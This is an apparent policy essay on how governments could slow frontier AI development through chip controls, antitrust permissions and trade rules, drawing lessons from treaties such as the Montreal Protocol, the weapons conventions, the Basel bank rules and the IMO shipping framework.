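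Controlling access to chips would affect training more strongly than most of the other levers do. A government could make each delivery of advanced chips depend on whether the buyer had obeyed limits on its last training run. A buyer that broke the limits would risk being unable to train its next model, which may be a far larger loss than a fine. Export licensing offices could apply this condition to buyers abroad. Applying it to developers in the United States would require Congress to pass a law, because export controls don't cover chips that an American company buys for use at home.

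In his June essay, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, with stricter controls than today's. Countries would join to get what members share. The coalition would also coordinate safety rules, and Amodei hopes the whole world might eventually join. Until then, members would have more chips, so the plan would slow China without slowing the leading companies. It would probably also make China less willing to discuss limits.

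### Permission for rivals to coordinate

Allowing companies to coordinate reduces the cost of waiting, while the other measures mostly make moving fast more expensive. In the example, a company that waits 60 days alone loses $1.6 billion in new sales and $2.5 billion from customers who leave. If all its main rivals wait too, most of those customers have nowhere better to go, and the loss falls towards $1.6 billion.

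Competition law is an obstacle to such agreements. America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products could be one. In September, Amodei asked the US government either to mediate such talks or to give narrow permission for them. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, since companies may lawfully hold the same opinion. Even so, such a lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to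 discourage their heads from meeting.

EU penalties create the wrong incentive, because a company risks a larger fine for unlawfully agreeing with its rivals to be careful than for being careless on its own. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, while the AI Act allows up to 3%. For the company in the example, the maximum fines would be $5 billion and $1.5 billion.

Companies may need less help to work together on safety than they say. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that they already have several ways to do it, with differing degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For example, they can describe a plan to the US Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Sharing a method for testing whether an agent will escape carries fairly little legal risk, but agreeing on how fast to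 improve products, which is the kind of cooperation that matters for pacing, carries much more.

Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption, and there is good reason to be suspicious of one. Companies allowed to hold back new models together can also keep prices high and spend less on research, and to outsiders this would look much like caution. A narrow permission could limit the danger by covering only a common waiting period and common tests, expiring after a year, forbidding any talk of prices or customers, and letting officials attend the meetings. An American permission wouldn't bind the Commission or private claimants in Europe, so the Commission would have to issue a matching one. The simplest solution is for governments to impose the wait themselves, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

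### Trade rules and the threat of tariffs

A government that sets conditions on foreign models may face retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries with additional tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Such threats can work. Canada had dropped its digital services tax that June, two days after he broke off trade talks over it.

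The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point would cost exporters and their American customers about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same, several times the largest fine in the example. Carmakers and drug companies would bear much of that cost and would ask the Commission to be lenient with an unrelated AI developer. An AI company that expects this may give the fine even less weight. The EU has so far kept its rules for the most advanced models. When it simplified the AI Act in summer 2026, it postponed duties for high-risk systems but left those rules unchanged, as Constantin noted in September.

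World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are a weaker constraint. They allow governments to regulate for safety but not to use safety as a pretext for protecting their own firms. A condition that in practice affected only American developers would be open to challenge, so it should apply equally to France's Mistral and to Chinese companies. Under WTO rules for goods, a regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard. Most frontier models reach customers as online services, which come under a separate agreement with its own exceptions, but a shared standard would help there too. The technical standards that Britain hopes to develop through the G20 would therefore be useful even if they begin as voluntary ones.

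Even a legal victory might not protect a small country. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Countries that set the same conditions together would be harder to punish one at a time. They could also agree to restrict trade with countries that stay outside, as the parties to the ozone treaty did, but restricting trade with the United States would cost most of them far more than they could gain.

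The US government threatens tariffs because it regards foreign AI rules as a burden on American companies. If Congress passed something like Amodei's June proposal, those companies would already meet most of the conditions. They would then want Europe, Japan and India to demand the same from Chinese competitors, and the US government would have a commercial reason to defend rules it now attacks.

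## What treaties on other technologies and industries achieved

Chemical makers, banks and shipowners have also had to weigh whether international rules would help or hurt them against their competitors. The agreements governments reached on those industries have had mixed results.

### Whether treaties work at all

More than 250,000 international treaties exist. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues combined the statistical research on their effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered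 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An effect of 10 with a standard error of 4 gives 2.5 whatever the units, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

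Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only trade and finance treaties had a measurable effect in the intended direction. They found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign it for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for violating it.

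Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for the Manchester Compact's guardrails on openness and independent checks. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties also appeared to do better when fewer countries negotiated them.

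Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the contacts and publicity around negotiations matter more than the legal steps that follow. Alternatively, governments may change their policies in advance so that they can sign.

The biggest weakness in this evidence is that countries choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members for other reasons. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) reran 94 statistical models from sixteen studies. Membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), had a "significant" effect on 34% of outcomes that had little or no theoretical connection with it. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone should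 produce about 5%. The paper predates the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, but it casts doubt on the kind of study pooled there, including the research that linked GATT to a large fall in child labour. The enforcement result has a similar problem, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

Z-statistics also depend on the amount of data, so a tiny effect in a huge dataset can score higher than a large effect in a few countries. And a treaty that every country has joined leaves no outsiders for comparison. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published in advance, lists comparisons by field, enforcement and number of member countries, so the team didn't choose them after seeing the results. The synthesis is good evidence that signing a treaty often changes little, but weaker evidence about why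 some treaties succeed.

### Who joined, and what they stood to lose

In Finke's view, AI carries the potential for extinction that governments associate with nuclear and biological weapons, and regulating it would demand the kind of economic sacrifice that environmental rules do. No single precedent has both features. Scher and colleagues also caution that the precedents for their draft treaty show its mechanisms are feasible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

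| Agreement | Who had to join | What outsiders lost | Who checked compliance | What industry stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The main producers and users of ozone-destroying chemicals | Trade with members in those chemicals | Governments reported; scientists measured the air | Large producers gained a market for substitutes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any country able to make such weapons | Almost nothing | Nobody had a right to inspect | Little changed |
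| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Countries with stockpiles or large chemical industries | Trade with members in certain chemicals | International inspectors | Companies accepted inspections and kept their export markets |
| Basel bank rules, from 1988 | Countries with large international banks | Trust from lenders and foreign regulators | National supervisors, later with peer reviews | Banks gave up some profit but could borrow more cheaply |
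| Shipping emissions framework, not adopted | Countries that register ships or receive them in port | Little, since members could apply the rules to any ship in their ports | Fuel records and port inspections | Users of clean fuel would gain on users of oil |

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole in the layer over Antarctica. The first version only required countries to halve production, but later changes required rich countries to stop by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

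The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Members then stopped buying CFCs from outsiders and later stopped selling to them. Each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them more reason to join. Rich members also set up a fund that has since given poorer ones more than $4 billion to help them switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined.

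The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted limits for years but came to support an international one in 1986. It could make substitutes, but they cost more and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal, so a ban that covered everyone created a market for them. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls the Montreal Protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and credits these economic opportunities for much of its success. The protocol ended almost 95% of CFC use. Progress was slower with methyl bromide, a pesticide whose users had no equally profitable replacement. American strawberry growers kept using it under exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline.

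Governments report their own production and trade, and no inspectorate routinely visits factories. But the chemicals end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 researchers announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

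Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in having few producers, and members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to non-members, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to sell CFCs. The main difference is that AI developers have no substitute to sell. The closest equivalent would be an equally capable, reliably safe model, which nobody yet knows how to build. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists available alternatives as one condition for the protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and help for those who bear the costs. Foreign scientists also cannot detect a secret training run by measuring the atmosphere, the way they can detect secret CFC production.

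The Montreal Protocol offers an answer to the American objection about sovereignty. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0, even though it lets a two-thirds majority of members tighten cuts on chemicals it already covers, and those decisions are binding even on members who voted against them.

### Two weapons bans

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

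The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. AI companies and governments could make almost the same argument against inspecting training runs.

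Updating the convention is difficult too. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would only have to make this duty explicit, but the article predicts that they will struggle to reach consensus.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member countries declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit them. In 2023 the inspectorate confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. This rule is much better than the consensus requirement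 in the draft AI treaty, but no country has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because the target might retaliate by demanding one too.

American chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for the treaty. It required members to restrict trade with non-members in chemicals that can be turned into weapons, and the industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate consented to ratification five days before the convention took effect.

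Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't prevent every violation. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 the treaty's members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

Small teams can do dangerous research in ordinary buildings in both biology and AI. Chemical plants are more like large data centres, which inspectors can find and visit. But weapons were a tiny part of the chemical business, so companies could give them up and keep their main products, whereas a limit on frontier training would restrict the product that AI developers' investors care about most. Many generals also thought chemical and biological weapons had limited military use, while some American strategists expect advanced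 AI to be decisive.

### Bank rules and the G20 in 2008

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agree on banking standards. The committee can't make law, so its members write the standards into their own national rules. The best-known standard sets how much of its own money, or capital, a bank must have to absorb losses.

In the 1980s, negotiations on bank capital rules stalled because each government feared that stricter rules would drive business to foreign banks. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so other governments had reason to expect that their banks would have to meet the standard too. Japan soon joined, and in 1988 the Basel Committee set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually applied this rule, though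 most had no seat on the committee.

Lenders charge a weakly capitalised bank more because they could lose their money if it failed, and foreign regulators can refuse to let it open branches. But these penalties did not stop the EU from largely keeping its version of the Basel Committee's rules after the committee judged it "materially non-compliant" in 2014. In 2024 and again in 2025, the European Commission postponed a set of rules on trading risks by a year because the United States had not adopted its own. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if rivals were less careful.

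The Financial Action Task Force, which sets non-binding standards against money laundering, puts more pressure on countries that lag behind. Its members review one another and publish a "grey list" of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listed country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents the task force's approach as a way to align national rules on AI chips without a treaty. Cloud companies would take the place of banks and check who was renting large amounts of computing power. But the paper notes that some developers own their chips and don't go through an intermediary.

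At the London G20 summit in April 2009, chaired by Gordon Brown, leaders promised tighter financial regulation and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate it. The Basel Committee agreed on much stricter capital rules, Basel III, in 2010, and banks had years to comply. Even with existing institutions and the pressure of a financial crisis, governments needed about two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed to settle the main rules. Britain will have one year as G20 president, and Enikos lists tight deadlines among the obstacles to its AI plan.

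One objection to Britain's plan is that few countries host frontier AI developers, whereas many had large banks in 2008. If the G20 agreed on limits for frontier AI, most members would be making promises about American and Chinese companies.

The Basel rules weaken this objection slightly, because two countries wrote the original standard and it spread to a hundred. But those two wanted the standard and controlled the markets everyone else needed. The United States and China could spread a limit on frontier AI in the same way, but only if they wanted one.

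Market discipline is also weaker for AI. A bank's lenders lose money if the bank takes too many risks, but an AI developer's investors may still profit from its speed when its agents harm someone else.

### The shipping framework

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 its UN regulator, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), set a target of net zero by around 2050. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to make the target binding.

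The framework set a stricter and a looser limit on a ship's emissions per unit of energy used, and both would tighten over time. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. Formal adoption required a two-thirds majority, after which the rules would take effect unless enough members objected.

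That vote never took place. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and in October 2025 members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. American-registered ships make up less than 1% of the world fleet by tonnage, so the United States had neither a veto nor much of the industry. It still delayed the framework with the help of Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. It would have much more power over an AI agreement, which would depend on companies subject to US law.

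In September 2026 the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) Net-Zero Framework survived another American attempt to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). By the time members met in London on 30 November, several delegations were arguing that the treaty the framework would amend did not permit mandatory payments. The IMO held further talks on the day reserved for the vote instead of voting (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*).

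The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote on the framework, but members agreed on an outline for a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline starts with a single limit, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and leaves the targets undecided. Companies that missed the targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. Most countries, including China and the EU's members, had backed the original framework.

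Members will negotiate over the new rules in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the organisation's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He said that forcing a vote that divided members could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks the rules would need. That concern is reasonable, but avoiding a vote to preserve unity gives a determined minority much the same power as a veto.

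Many shipowners want a deal on the Net-Zero Framework. The International Chamber of Shipping, their trade body, said the industry needed one set of global rules before it could invest billions in ships that use new fuels, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). It also wants the global rules to replace regional carbon charges, so that ships don't pay twice. The heads of AI companies who ask for common limits are in a similar position, because a company in either industry that acts alone has higher costs than its rivals. In shipping, industry support wasn't enough to overcome the American government's opposition.

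Ships are easier to regulate than AI models in one way, because they have to enter foreign ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Congress required tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls. The International Maritime Organization adopted a similar worldwide rule in 1992, partly because owners were already having to build such ships for the American market. A national AI law could spread in the same way if it governed sales in a large market, but it would not cover models that companies use only internally.

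### Legal form, enforcement and incentives

Countries can have strong reasons to follow an agreement that isn't legally binding, and weak reasons to follow one that is. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale even though the treaty is binding, while banks across the world follow most of the Basel rules, which aren't. These two cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how agreements usually turn out.

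A voluntary code without penalties can be as weak as an unenforced treaty. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries needed. Four years later, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* surveyed people in four rich countries who knew the subject. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. Recruiters still gained from hiring these workers and faced no penalty for it.

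Making an agreement legally binding matters most when enforcement depends on it, and much less otherwise. Inspectors, for example, need a legal right to enter a factory or data centre. A treaty can also protect members from some legal challenges when they restrict trade with non-members.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary measures can help with early coordination but won't be enough for frontier AI, because companies and governments have too much to gain by defecting. This is convincing for a long halt in training, which would require large sacrifices and intrusive checks, but less so for common tests or incident reports, which require little of developers. A non-binding safety standard could slow a developer more than a treaty that only required reports, if the countries that supply advanced chips refused to sell to companies that didn't meet the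 standard.
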